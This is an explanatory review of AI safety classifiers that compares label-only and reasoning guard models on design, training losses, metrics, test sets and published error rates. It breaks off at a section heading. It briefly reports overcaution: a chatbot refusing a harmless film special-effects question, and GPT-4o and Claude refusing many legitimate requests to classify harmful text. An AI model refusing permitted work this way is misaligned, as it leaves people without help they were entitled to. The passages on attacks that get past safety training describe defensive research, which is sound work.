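# Generative and Binary Safety Classifiers: Accuracy, Rubric Design and Interpretability

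## What a safety classifier does and what it can output

A safety classifier, or guard model, is an AI model that reads what a person types to a chatbot, or what the chatbot writes back, and decides whether the text breaks the operator's policy. The policy is a written description of the content the operator does not allow, such as instructions for building weapons or encouragement of suicide. The classifier's decision is called the verdict. Companies also train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but some attacks get past that training. A separate model that only checks text gives the operator a second chance to stop a harmful exchange.

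Most guard models are language models, so they can return anything from one word to several paragraphs. Designers disagree about how much a guard should write. A direct-label classifier returns only a label or a score. A reasoning guard writes out its reasoning step by step (a "chain of thought") before giving its verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued in *GuardReasoner* that written reasoning makes a guard more accurate and easier to understand. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same model with and without the reasoning and found no gain in accuracy. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what each side measures and which test data it uses.

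### Where guard models sit and who uses them

An operator can check the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, check the reply before the user sees it, or do both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two different tasks, because users mostly ask for information and help while the chatbot provides them. Its model can do either task, depending on a few words in its instructions. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) favours judging the question and answer together. It argues that a good answer can make a risky question harmless, and that a system that blocks every risky question turns away people whom the chatbot could have guided in a better direction.

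In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how much a guard can change a chatbot's responses. They sent Tulu-2, an open chatbot, 2,000 harmful prompts disguised to defeat safety training and 250 harmless prompts in a similar style. Whenever the guard flagged a prompt or a reply, the system substituted a refusal. Without a guard, Tulu-2 complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. With WildGuard, the team's own guard, the figure fell to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%, or one prompt in 250. With Meta's Llama Guard 2 instead, 53.1% of the attacks still worked. WildGuard had an advantage because part of its training data came from the same research project as the test prompts.

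Companies that run chatbots use safety classifiers, as do businesses that build products on those chatbots and may want stricter rules, for a school for instance. Online platforms are interested too, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) names Discord among the early testers. Researchers use safety classifiers to measure how often attacks on chatbots succeed. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a classifier reads each reply and marks whether the attack succeeded, and the main result is the share of attacks that did. An unreliable classifier therefore distorts the safety results of every chatbot it grades. *HarmBench* tested earlier classifiers on awkward cases, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, and many of them failed.

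### From moderation services to reasoning guards

Early tools such as Google's Perspective API scored comments on websites for rudeness and abuse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. It is a small GPT model in which the layer that predicts the next word is replaced by eight small networks, each scoring one category of harm. The classifier learns the policy from thousands of labelled examples rather than from a written version, so changing the policy means retraining. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, includes the list of forbidden categories in the model's input, so users can replace it with their own. Inan and colleagues built it from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, training it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts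 and replies. Most of the open guards of 2024, including WildGuard, were likewise mid-sized language models that write their verdicts as text. Reasoning guards arrived in 2025 with GuardReasoner and, that October, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about whatever policy a developer supplies.

### One message and six kinds of output

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. In one, a user directing a film asks for the best way to blow up a fake hospital, which is a reasonable question for a special-effects crew. A version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chatbot refused, saying that blowing up a fake hospital is unethical. The prompt is a borderline case for a safety classifier because a careless reply might include a working recipe for explosives. The outputs in this table are invented, but they follow formats that real classifiers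 use.

| Form of output | What a guard might return for the film question | A system that returns this form |
|---|---|---|
| Label | safe | Llama Guard |
| Probability | 0.35 that the message is unsafe | OpenAI's moderation service |
| Category code | unsafe, O1 (violence and hate) | Llama Guard |
| Severity level | violence: 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 | Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety |
| Answers to a rubric | harmful request: no; reply is a refusal: yes; harmful reply: no | WildGuard |
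| Rationale and verdict | "The user is staging an explosion for a film and names no real target. Safe." | GuardReasoner |

A label alone is easy to act on but doesn't show how close the decision was. A probability does, and it lets operators set different thresholds for the same model. A homework helper for children might block everything above 0.2, while a screenwriting tool might block only what scores above 0.8. Category codes identify the rule at stake, so an operator can respond to a message about self-harm with a helpline number and block one about fraud.

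Severity and probability are separate. A guard can assign a probability near 1 that one message contains a mild insult, and a probability of only about 0.5 that another asks for help with a bomb. Markov and colleagues built severity into their categories. Their lowest level for violence covers neutral depictions in context, which they allow; the next covers threats and support for violence; the highest covers extremely graphic material. The film question fits best at the lowest level.

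A rubric breaks a policy into criteria, levels or questions that the judge considers one by one. WildGuard's three yes-or-no questions are about as short as a rubric can be, but they provide information that a single label doesn't. In the table's example, the chatbot has refused a harmless request. A safe/unsafe guard would label the reply safe, while WildGuard's answers of "no, yes, no" (the request is harmless, the chatbot refused, and the reply is harmless) identify an unnecessary refusal. A longer rubric for the same message might include whether the user names a real building or wants exact quantities of a real explosive.

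A rationale is the text a guard outputs as the reason for its verdict. It is the only one of these outputs that a person can dispute sentence by sentence, but it may not reflect what produced the verdict. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how well it does. A guard can return a probability, a code, a severity level or a set of rubric answers without written reasoning, and many direct-label classifiers return several of these at once.

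### Three meanings of "generative"

The literature calls guard models "generative" for three unrelated reasons, and a good deal of confusion follows.

In one sense, "generative" describes only how a classifier produces its label. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to output either "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and they use the probability of that token as the classifier's score. The older alternative is a classification head, a small layer that turns the model's internal summary of the text into one score per label. Both methods can produce a verdict in a single pass over the input. Llama Guard is generative in this sense, and it outputs only a binary label if the operator stops it after one token.

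In its second meaning, the word describes a model that writes reasoning before the label. Na puts the difference in a formula. For an input x, reasoning tokens r₁ to r_T and a verdict y, a reasoning guard models

P(r, y | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(y | x, r).

The model generates each token of its reasoning based on the tokens before it, and the verdict depends on the input and the whole chain of reasoning. If the model samples tokens at random, a second run can produce a different chain and possibly a different verdict. Longer chains also take more computation, because each token requires another step.

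The third meaning is the oldest in statistics. A generative classifier models what each class of text looks like, then checks which class fits the text in hand better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard of this kind, LLaDA-Guard. It hides some of the words in a message and measures how well it can fill them back in, once with the label "safe" in view and once with the label "unsafe". After repeating this with different words hidden, it computes

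s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

A positive s means that "unsafe" explains the message better. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the message is unsafe is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 2 corresponds to about 88%. The advantage of such a model is that it has to account for every word, whereas a guard that predicts only a label can rely on a few trigger phrases. Lek and colleagues showed this by revealing a prompt about credit card details to several guards one word at a time. In the guards that predict a label token, that phrase dominated the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the sentence could flip the decision. They also ran the same test on all of XSTest. LLaDA-Guard doesn't write an explanation either and outputs only a number.

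It is clearer to sort guards by what they output. This makes Llama Guard, LLaDA-Guard and OpenAI's 2022 model direct-label classifiers, and GuardReasoner a reasoning guard.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a classifier checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 120, and 80 of those flags are correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
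| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80 / 120 = 66.7%.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 72.7%. It sits closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would.
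- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags: 40 / 900 = 4.4%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, would be 94%, only four percentage points above the 90% that a classifier would score if it never flagged anything.

A false-positive rate of 4.4% may be too high for real traffic, where harmful content can be rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. In 100,000 such prompts, a self-harm detector with the recall and false-positive rate of the example would catch 32 of the 40 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 4,440 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Test sets contain a far larger share of harmful material, so precision and F1 can be much higher on a test set than in deployment.

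If a guard returns a score, its operator can adjust this balance by changing the threshold, the score above which the system flags a message. Suppose raising the threshold in the example cuts the flags from 120 to 60, of which 55 are correct. Recall drops to 55% and F1 to 68.8%, so the classifier is worse by the usual measure, but false alarms fall from 40 to 5, and a busy service might prefer that result. For this reason, some researchers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the classifier flags no more than, say, 1% of harmless items, then measure the share of harmful items it still catches. Na argues that this is the figure that matters in production. A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. A guard that returns only a label has a single setting, so researchers can't compute either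 measure for it.

A guard's scores are calibrated if they match how often messages are harmful. For example, about 70% of a large batch of messages scored 0.7 should be harmful. A badly calibrated guard can still rank messages in the right order, but its scores are not reliable estimates of the probability of harm.

Average scores also depend on which test sets are included and how they are weighted. WildGuard's F1 for prompts is 86.1% in Rao et al. and 78.0% in Liu et al., although the two papers report identical scores for each test set they share. Rao et al. took a plain mean of five sets. Liu et al. added a sixth and weighted each set by size, which gives the most weight to ToxicChat, the largest set and the one on which WildGuard scores lowest.

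### The test sets

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. Four researchers on the team did the labelling, and about 7.1% of the messages were toxic. To save work, they used Perspective API to set aside 4,668 messages that it scored as very unlikely to be toxic. In a trial, that filter missed one toxic message out of 48.

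The OpenAI moderation set contains 1,680 passages from public web pages and language models, labeled with OpenAI's 2022 categories. WildGuardTest contains 1,725 pairs of prompts and replies, almost entirely synthetic and including many disguised attacks. Three annotators judged each pair.

HarmBench was created to test chatbots, and researchers studying guard models later adopted it. Its research team wrote 510 harmful tasks by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. BeaverTails pairs provocative questions with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. More than 70 paid annotators checked the pairs against 14 categories of harm. XSTest, the source of the film question, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts, all written by its research team. Rao and colleagues added chatbot replies, which human annotators labelled.

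The table below gives the counts that Rao and colleagues list. They use only part of some sets, such as ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and their totals for WildGuardTest are slightly higher than the 1,725 pairs they report in their main text.

| Test set | What the guard judges | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | prompts | 2,491 | 362 |
| OpenAI moderation set | passages | 1,158 | 522 |
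| WildGuardTest | prompts | 946 | 810 |
| WildGuardTest | replies | 1,467 | 299 |
| HarmBench | prompts | 0 | 239 |
| HarmBench | replies | 329 | 273 |
| BeaverTails | replies | 1,288 | 1,733 |
| XSTest with replies | replies | 368 or 78 | 78 or 368 |

The last row reflects a discrepancy in the WildGuard paper, whose main text and appendix give the two counts in opposite orders. The HarmBench prompts include no harmless items, so false alarms are impossible. F1 on that set therefore depends only on recall, and a guard that flagged every message would score 100%.

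The sets are also outdated, since all of them date from 2022 to 2024 and the replies in BeaverTails come from a chatbot far weaker than those in use now. They also define harm differently from one another, so a guard can score lower on a set whose policy differs from the one it learned in training.

People disagree even when they apply the same policy. Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement between annotators on the safe/unsafe label in BeaverTails. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of a guard's measured errors on these datasets are cases on which annotators disagreed, and a gap of one or two F1 points between two guards is small compared with this disagreement.

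## The case for classifiers that output only a label or score

The argument for direct-label classifiers starts from the small number of possible answers. A guard that checks a prompt usually chooses between two verdicts that the operator fixed in advance. Na calls this "a bounded labeling decision" and contrasts it with mathematics and symbolic problems, where written reasoning has clearly helped language models. A person solving an equation needs each line to reach the next, but deciding whether a message asks for help with a bomb usually requires only understanding the message. A language model does most of that processing in its layers before it outputs anything.

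Another advantage of omitting the rationale is that every term in the training loss measures how well the classifier predicts the verdict. A reasoning guard is also trained to predict every token of its example rationales. If a rationale is 100 tokens long and the verdict is three, about 97% of the loss terms measure how well the model predicts the wording of the rationale.

Na limits the argument to short, single-step decisions and expects written reasoning to help more when a policy has several dependent conditions or requires looking something up. For example, a pharmacy might let verified staff ask about dosages, but let them ask about controlled drugs only if a prescription is on file. A guard applying that rule has to combine whether the user is verified staff, whether the drug is controlled, and whether a prescription is on file.

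### From text to a probability

LeanGuard, the classifier that Na released, is built on an encoder, a kind of language model that reads text but doesn't write any. It has 395 million parameters and works as follows:

1. The encoder splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the tokens before and after it. In the question about blowing up a fake hospital for a film, the vector for "blow" can absorb "fake" and "film" wherever they appear.
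3. The encoder combines the results into one vector, h, for the whole text.
4. For each question about the text, a linear layer multiplies the numbers in h by learned weights and adds them up. This gives one score for "harmless" (z₀) and one for "harmful" (z₁).
5. A standard formula converts the two scores into a probability of harm:

p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

If the "harmless" score is higher by 1, p is 0.27. LeanGuard has three linear layers, which predict whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot complied, and whether the reply is harmful. All three use the same h, so the encoder runs only once.

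A decoder, the type of model used in Llama Guard and most chatbots, can do the same job. It reads from left to right, so only its last position has access to the whole text. The classifier takes that position's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" and applies the same formula. Na trained a small Llama model this way, computing the loss only on the verdict, but didn't test whether reading in both directions by itself gives encoders an advantage.

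Both designs can learn from the cross-entropy loss. For a message with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If a message is harmful and the classifier gives the harmful label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. LeanGuard adds up the losses for its three questions.

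This loss also determines what the score means. If annotators marked 70% of a set of nearly identical training messages as harmful, the average loss on those messages is lowest when the classifier gives them a score of 0.7. The score therefore estimates the probability that an annotator would mark a message as harmful, although a model that has memorised its training data will be overconfident.

A classifier can therefore tolerate a fair number of random labelling mistakes. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the best score for a clearly harmful type of message drops from 1 to 0.7, which is still above 0.5. When Na corrupted 30% of LeanGuard's training labels, its average F1 fell only from 83.0% to 80.6%. A smaller label-only model lost accuracy almost twice as fast. Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so the experiment can't show whether label-only or reasoning guards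 tolerate mistakes better. Real mistakes can also be systematic. If every annotator misreads the same slang term, q itself is wrong and more data won't fix it.

### From a probability to an action

The right threshold for blocking a message depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a harmful message. Blocking a message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

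p > F / (F + M).

If the scores are calibrated, the threshold should be 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 when the two are equally bad. An operator can also set two thresholds, for example blocking everything above 0.9 and sending anything between 0.4 and 0.9 to a human reviewer.

A classifier's threshold is a single number that developers can change without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that returns both yes-or-no flags and scores for 13 categories, so developers can use OpenAI's flags or set their own thresholds. Reasoning guards can also provide a score, taken from the probability of the verdict token, but Na found that these scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes fine adjustment harder.

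Direct-label classifiers are also easy to test. Their calculations involve no randomness, so the same message gets the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. When a user appeals, staff can run the message again and reproduce the decision. After an update, developers can rerun 10,000 old messages and list every verdict that changed. An operator can make a reasoning guard nearly as repeatable by turning off random sampling, but would still have to wait for it to write out its reasoning.

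### How a classifier learns a rule it never reads

OpenAI explains in its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard that a traditional classifier infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The annotators read the policy, and the classifier learns it indirectly from their labels.

Markov and colleagues report that when the labelling instructions for OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels made the model harder to train. The team met regularly to review ambiguous cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

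They also needed enough harmful examples, which are rare in real traffic. They scored a large random sample of traffic with the current model. For labelling, they chose some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. This approach, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many undesired examples and improved performance on rare categories up to tenfold.

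To find mislabelled examples, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the cases where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the cases with a mismatch.

### Why labels can beat a written policy

In its launch announcement for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons directly from a policy, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The announcement gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't explain the result.

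One likely explanation is that written policies have gaps. A rule against supporting violence may not specify whether it applies to a question about special effects. Annotators have to decide, and after tens of thousands of decisions the training set covers many situations that the policy's writers never considered. A model given only the policy must predict how the company would decide those cases.

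The training examples can also come from the service's own traffic, so they reflect its typical slang, formats and message lengths. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where messages were usually much longer.

The classifier may simply be learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. If the same team labels the test set, the classifier gets credit for repeating those mistakes, while a model that applies the policy correctly loses points. That would inflate the classifier's measured advantage, though this might not matter to an operator who mainly wants to reproduce its own reviewers' decisions.

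The number of labels matters because many operators don't have tens of thousands of them. Na's encoder reached an F1 of 81.4% with about 32,000 examples, a quarter of the training corpus, which is roughly 1.5 points below its score with all 127,465. A gaming forum that wants to screen posts about cheating, an example from OpenAI's announcement, is unlikely to have 32,000 labelled posts. OpenAI recommends the reasoning guard for operators in that position.

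### What an operator gives up

An operator can make a direct-label classifier stricter about violence in general by lowering one threshold. Changing what a category covers is harder. Under OpenAI's current categories, abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment, because chess players are not a protected group, while the same abuse aimed at a religion counts as hate. If OpenAI decided to treat hobbies like religions, annotators would have to relabel the affected examples and engineers would have to retrain the model.

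Na argues that a small encoder is still cheaper to retrain than a reasoning guard, which needs new written rationales as well as new labels. That holds for guards such as GuardReasoner, which learn a fixed policy in training. But with gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can edit the policy text without retraining the model.

A direct-label classifier also can't give users a reason for blocking a message beyond a category name. Na accepts that a written rationale helps people who review decisions, and suggests generating one after the decision, and only on request.

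The most serious drawback is that the rule the classifier applies may differ from the policy without anyone noticing. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The model had learned this from biased training data, and nothing in the written policy would have warned a reader about it. Markov and colleagues responded with 69,000 synthetic examples that paired insults with either groups of people or objects such as a "black blanket", to teach the model that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. The area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

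### Publishing error rates

A developer can make a classifier more transparent by publishing how often it is wrong and on what kinds of input, without explaining individual decisions. OpenAI (2026) did this on November 16, 2026, when it published a model card for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. A model card describes a model's training, performance and known weaknesses.

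Platforms can recognise known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of earlier cases, but they need classifiers to find new ones. Until this release, classifier makers had disclosed very little. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some tools learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and can miss images that don't show the child's face. Safety engineers choosing between products typically couldn't find out which method a vendor used.

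OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. The evaluation included offline tests, a breakdown by demographic group, an online evaluation and trials by early partners. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the online and partner results. The demographic figures come from *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026).

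| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| User-uploaded images, compared with OpenAI's existing tool | 48% fewer images flagged, with about as many abusive images found | Relative precision |
| Trial by fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at high scores |
| Trial by invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Enforcement after a flag |
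| Trial by SafetyKit | Detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one type of material |
| Abusive images tagged as Black | 61.3% flagged | Recall for one group |
| Abusive images tagged as other racial groups | 84.5% to 90.3% flagged | Recall for the other groups |

If the new tool finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags, each flag is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate of "about twice", and human reviewers would have roughly half as many images to check. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

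The results by race are the best argument for this kind of transparency. The classifier missed 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the 9.7% to 15.5% it missed in the other groups. A written reason for each verdict would not have exposed this gap, which appears only when someone counts errors across many images. The error counts don't show what causes the gap, and Rodriguez and colleagues call on OpenAI to investigate. They add that other developers' classifiers may have similar gaps, which outsiders can't check because those developers don't publish model cards.

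ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists other weaknesses disclosed in the card. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. According to the card, precision on real traffic can also differ greatly from precision on a prepared test set. Platforms can use this information to choose thresholds and decide how many human reviewers they need. ROOST isn't neutral, since it connected the classifier to its own free moderation software for the launch, and one of Rodriguez's co-authors, Camille François, works at ROOST.

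Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so readers have to trust OpenAI's own counts. According to ROOST, the card calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

Published figures can also be too limited for developers to act on. OpenAI's June 2026 document on its general moderation model reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. These figures show which categories are weaker, but the document gives no false-positive rates for the flags developers receive. The tests date from September 2024, and the category scores cover only text, although the model also accepts images.

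Developers of reasoning guards can also publish error rates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitoring system that includes a "Safety Reasoning Model" and blocks prompts and finished images that break its policy. Someone can still check each of these decisions and count the errors.

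## The case for classifiers that reason in writing before the verdict

Direct-label classifiers work best when a service has a settled policy and thousands of labelled examples. Supporters of reasoning guards focus mostly on other situations. They argue that written reasoning helps a guard judge ambiguous messages, recognise kinds of harm missing from its training data, and follow newly written rules, and that it leaves a record people can check.

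The argument about ambiguity draws on psychology. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary classification to fast, intuitive thinking and written reasoning to slow, deliberate thinking. In the question about blowing up a fake hospital for a film, "blow up" and "hospital" both suggest harm. A reasoning guard can first write that the building is fake and that the user is directing a film. Those sentences become part of its input, so the verdict can draw on them. A direct-label classifier has to weigh the same details within a fixed number of layers.

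Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *RSafe* that a guard trained to work out why a message breaks a rule can apply that skill to rules it never saw in training. Their example of an unfamiliar harm is a user who wants to move secretly into an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent. Google's ShieldGemma failed to flag the request because it was trained on only four categories of harm, none of which covers it. Liu and colleagues add that GuardReasoner can describe a harm in its own words instead of choosing from a list, though they give only one example.

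### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

A general chatbot can explain its verdicts when asked, but chatbots often refuse to handle harmful text, even when the task is to classify it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o refused 36.8% of such requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 45.9%. The team trained GuardReasoner, a dedicated guard, in two stages from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

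They first needed examples of reasoning, because existing datasets had only labels. They took 127,544 examples from four public datasets. WildGuard's training set supplied 68% of them, and the rest came from BeaverTails, ToxicChat and NVIDIA's Aegis. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, the chatbot's reply and the correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning that leads to those labels. They told it to think step by step, make each step as small as possible, keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion and follow a fixed format. GPT-4o produced 460,659 steps, an average of 3.6 per example.

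GPT-4o had the dataset's label before it started writing, so it wrote each of these traces to justify that label, even when the label was wrong.

The first training stage teaches the model to imitate the traces. For instructions I, prompt X, reply S, reasoning R and labels Y, the loss on one example is

L = −log P(R, Y | I, X, S).

The model learns to write the reasoning and then the labels, which answer the same three questions as WildGuard's labels. After this stage, it can reason in the right format, but its verdict on borderline messages may change between runs.

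The second stage concentrates on those messages. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Liu and colleagues build the pairs as follows:

1. The model answers each training message several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. The team keeps only the messages that received both correct and incorrect answers. They call these hard samples.
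3. Three more models, each trained without one of the three smaller datasets, go through the same process and find additional hard samples.
4. For each hard sample, the team randomly picks one correct answer, with its reasoning, as the preferred output and one incorrect answer as the rejected output.

This gave about 15,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The loss on each pair is

L = −α log σ(A − B),

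where

A = β log [P(preferred output) / P_ref(preferred output)]

and B is the same expression for the rejected output. P is the probability under the model in training, and P_ref is the probability under a reference model that stays fixed. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.01 here, controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

If the model starts out identical to the reference, A and B are both 0 and the loss is 0.69 × α. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more likely or the rejected output becomes less likely. When A − B reaches 1, the loss is 0.31 × α. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for messages the model usually gets wrong.

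Suppose the model answers the film question four times. Three answers label it harmful, and the fourth correctly treats it as a request about special effects. Because most of the answers are wrong, the message gets a weight above 1. Training then makes both the reasoning and the label of the fourth answer more likely relative to those of one of the other three.

The preference stage therefore rewards a correct verdict and the reasoning before it, without checking the reasoning. If the fourth answer had called the question harmless because the model misread "hospital" as "hotel", it would have earned the same reward. Labelling errors can also mislead training. If annotators had marked the film question as harmful, training would have favoured one of the three bad answers over the good one.

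The second stage made only a small difference to accuracy, raising the largest model's average F1 from 83.3% to 84.0%.

### Critiques after the verdict, and rewards without examples

ThinkGuard also learns from larger models' explanations, but it outputs its verdict first, then any categories violated, then a critique. Wen and colleagues started from Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard. They had GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 write critiques of BeaverTails examples, again giving them the correct labels. An operator who doesn't need the critique can stop the model after the verdict. The critique comes too late to change the verdict, so any gain in accuracy must come from training on critiques.

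To measure that gain, Wen and colleagues also trained Llama Guard 3 on the labels alone. ThinkGuard's average F1 across four test sets was 74.8%, compared with 72.3% for the label-only version. On BeaverTails itself, ThinkGuard was 2.1 percentage points ahead on accuracy but 1.4 behind on F1.

They also tried putting the explanation before the verdict, as GuardReasoner does. This table compares the three versions on BeaverTails after training on 15,000 examples. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each harm category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

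| Training format | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.1% | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 81.2% | 82.3% | 76.4% |
| Explanation, then verdict | 78.1% | 81.7% | 69.3% |

Writing the explanation first gave worse results than writing none. This is evidence against the claim that a guard should reason before it decides, although the choice of base model may have influenced the result. Llama Guard models already give the verdict first, so the explanation-first version had to learn a new output order, while the other two versions could keep the existing one.

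RSafe learns to reason without any example explanations. Zheng and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chatbot, and about 10,000 public examples with labels. For each message, the model writes four attempts, and a simple program scores them:

reward = w × format + (1 − w) × accuracy.

Format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, and accuracy is 1 if the verdict also matches the label. The weight w balances the two. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. If only one attempt is right, training makes that attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that message. So RSafe learns mostly from messages on which its verdict varies, much as GuardReasoner does in its second stage. Unlike GuardReasoner, it develops its own reasoning instead of imitating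 GPT-4o's. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits RSafe to the reasoning ability of the chatbot it started from.

RSafe's instructions list 18 categories of harm, which an operator can replace. When Zheng and colleagues swapped in the categories from WildGuardTest, a test set that RSafe had not trained on, F1 rose from 77.2% to 82.3% without retraining. They didn't try the same swap on a version that gives no reasoning, so the better-fitting list may explain the entire gain.

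### Giving the guard a policy to read

OpenAI took this flexibility further with gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a policy that the developer writes and the content to classify, then outputs its reasoning and a conclusion about where the content falls under the policy. The developer decides what to do with the conclusion. A site that hosts product reviews, for example, could describe what a fake review looks like, read the model's reasoning on a few hundred reviews, and reword the policy wherever the model misapplied it. Developers can also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

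The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool trained by reinforcement fine-tuning. The model repeatedly labelled content under a policy and earned a reward when its label matched the judgement of human experts. As with RSafe, the reward depends on the verdict. If the training tasks cover many policies, the model can't score well by memorising one and has to work out what each policy implies. The announcement doesn't say how many policies or expert judgements OpenAI used.

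OpenAI changes Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new product with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy after seeing how people use the product.

OpenAI recommends the approach in four situations:

- The harm is new or changing, so the policy has to change quickly.
- The subject is too nuanced for smaller classifiers.
- The developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.
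- Speed matters less than accurate labels that come with an explanation.

The advice about nuanced subjects is compatible with OpenAI's suggestion of a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, despite their apparent conflict, if the choice of classifier depends on how many labeled examples a developer has.

Training a model to apply policies appears to help. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that counts an answer as correct only if the model is right under every policy supplied. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from.

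Writing a good policy is difficult, however. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on six subjects, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and violent roleplay. OpenAI explained that even experienced teams often struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent decisions or filters that block too much. Zheng and colleagues describe the same limit for RSafe, which can only apply categories that its users can put into words.

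### One message under two policies

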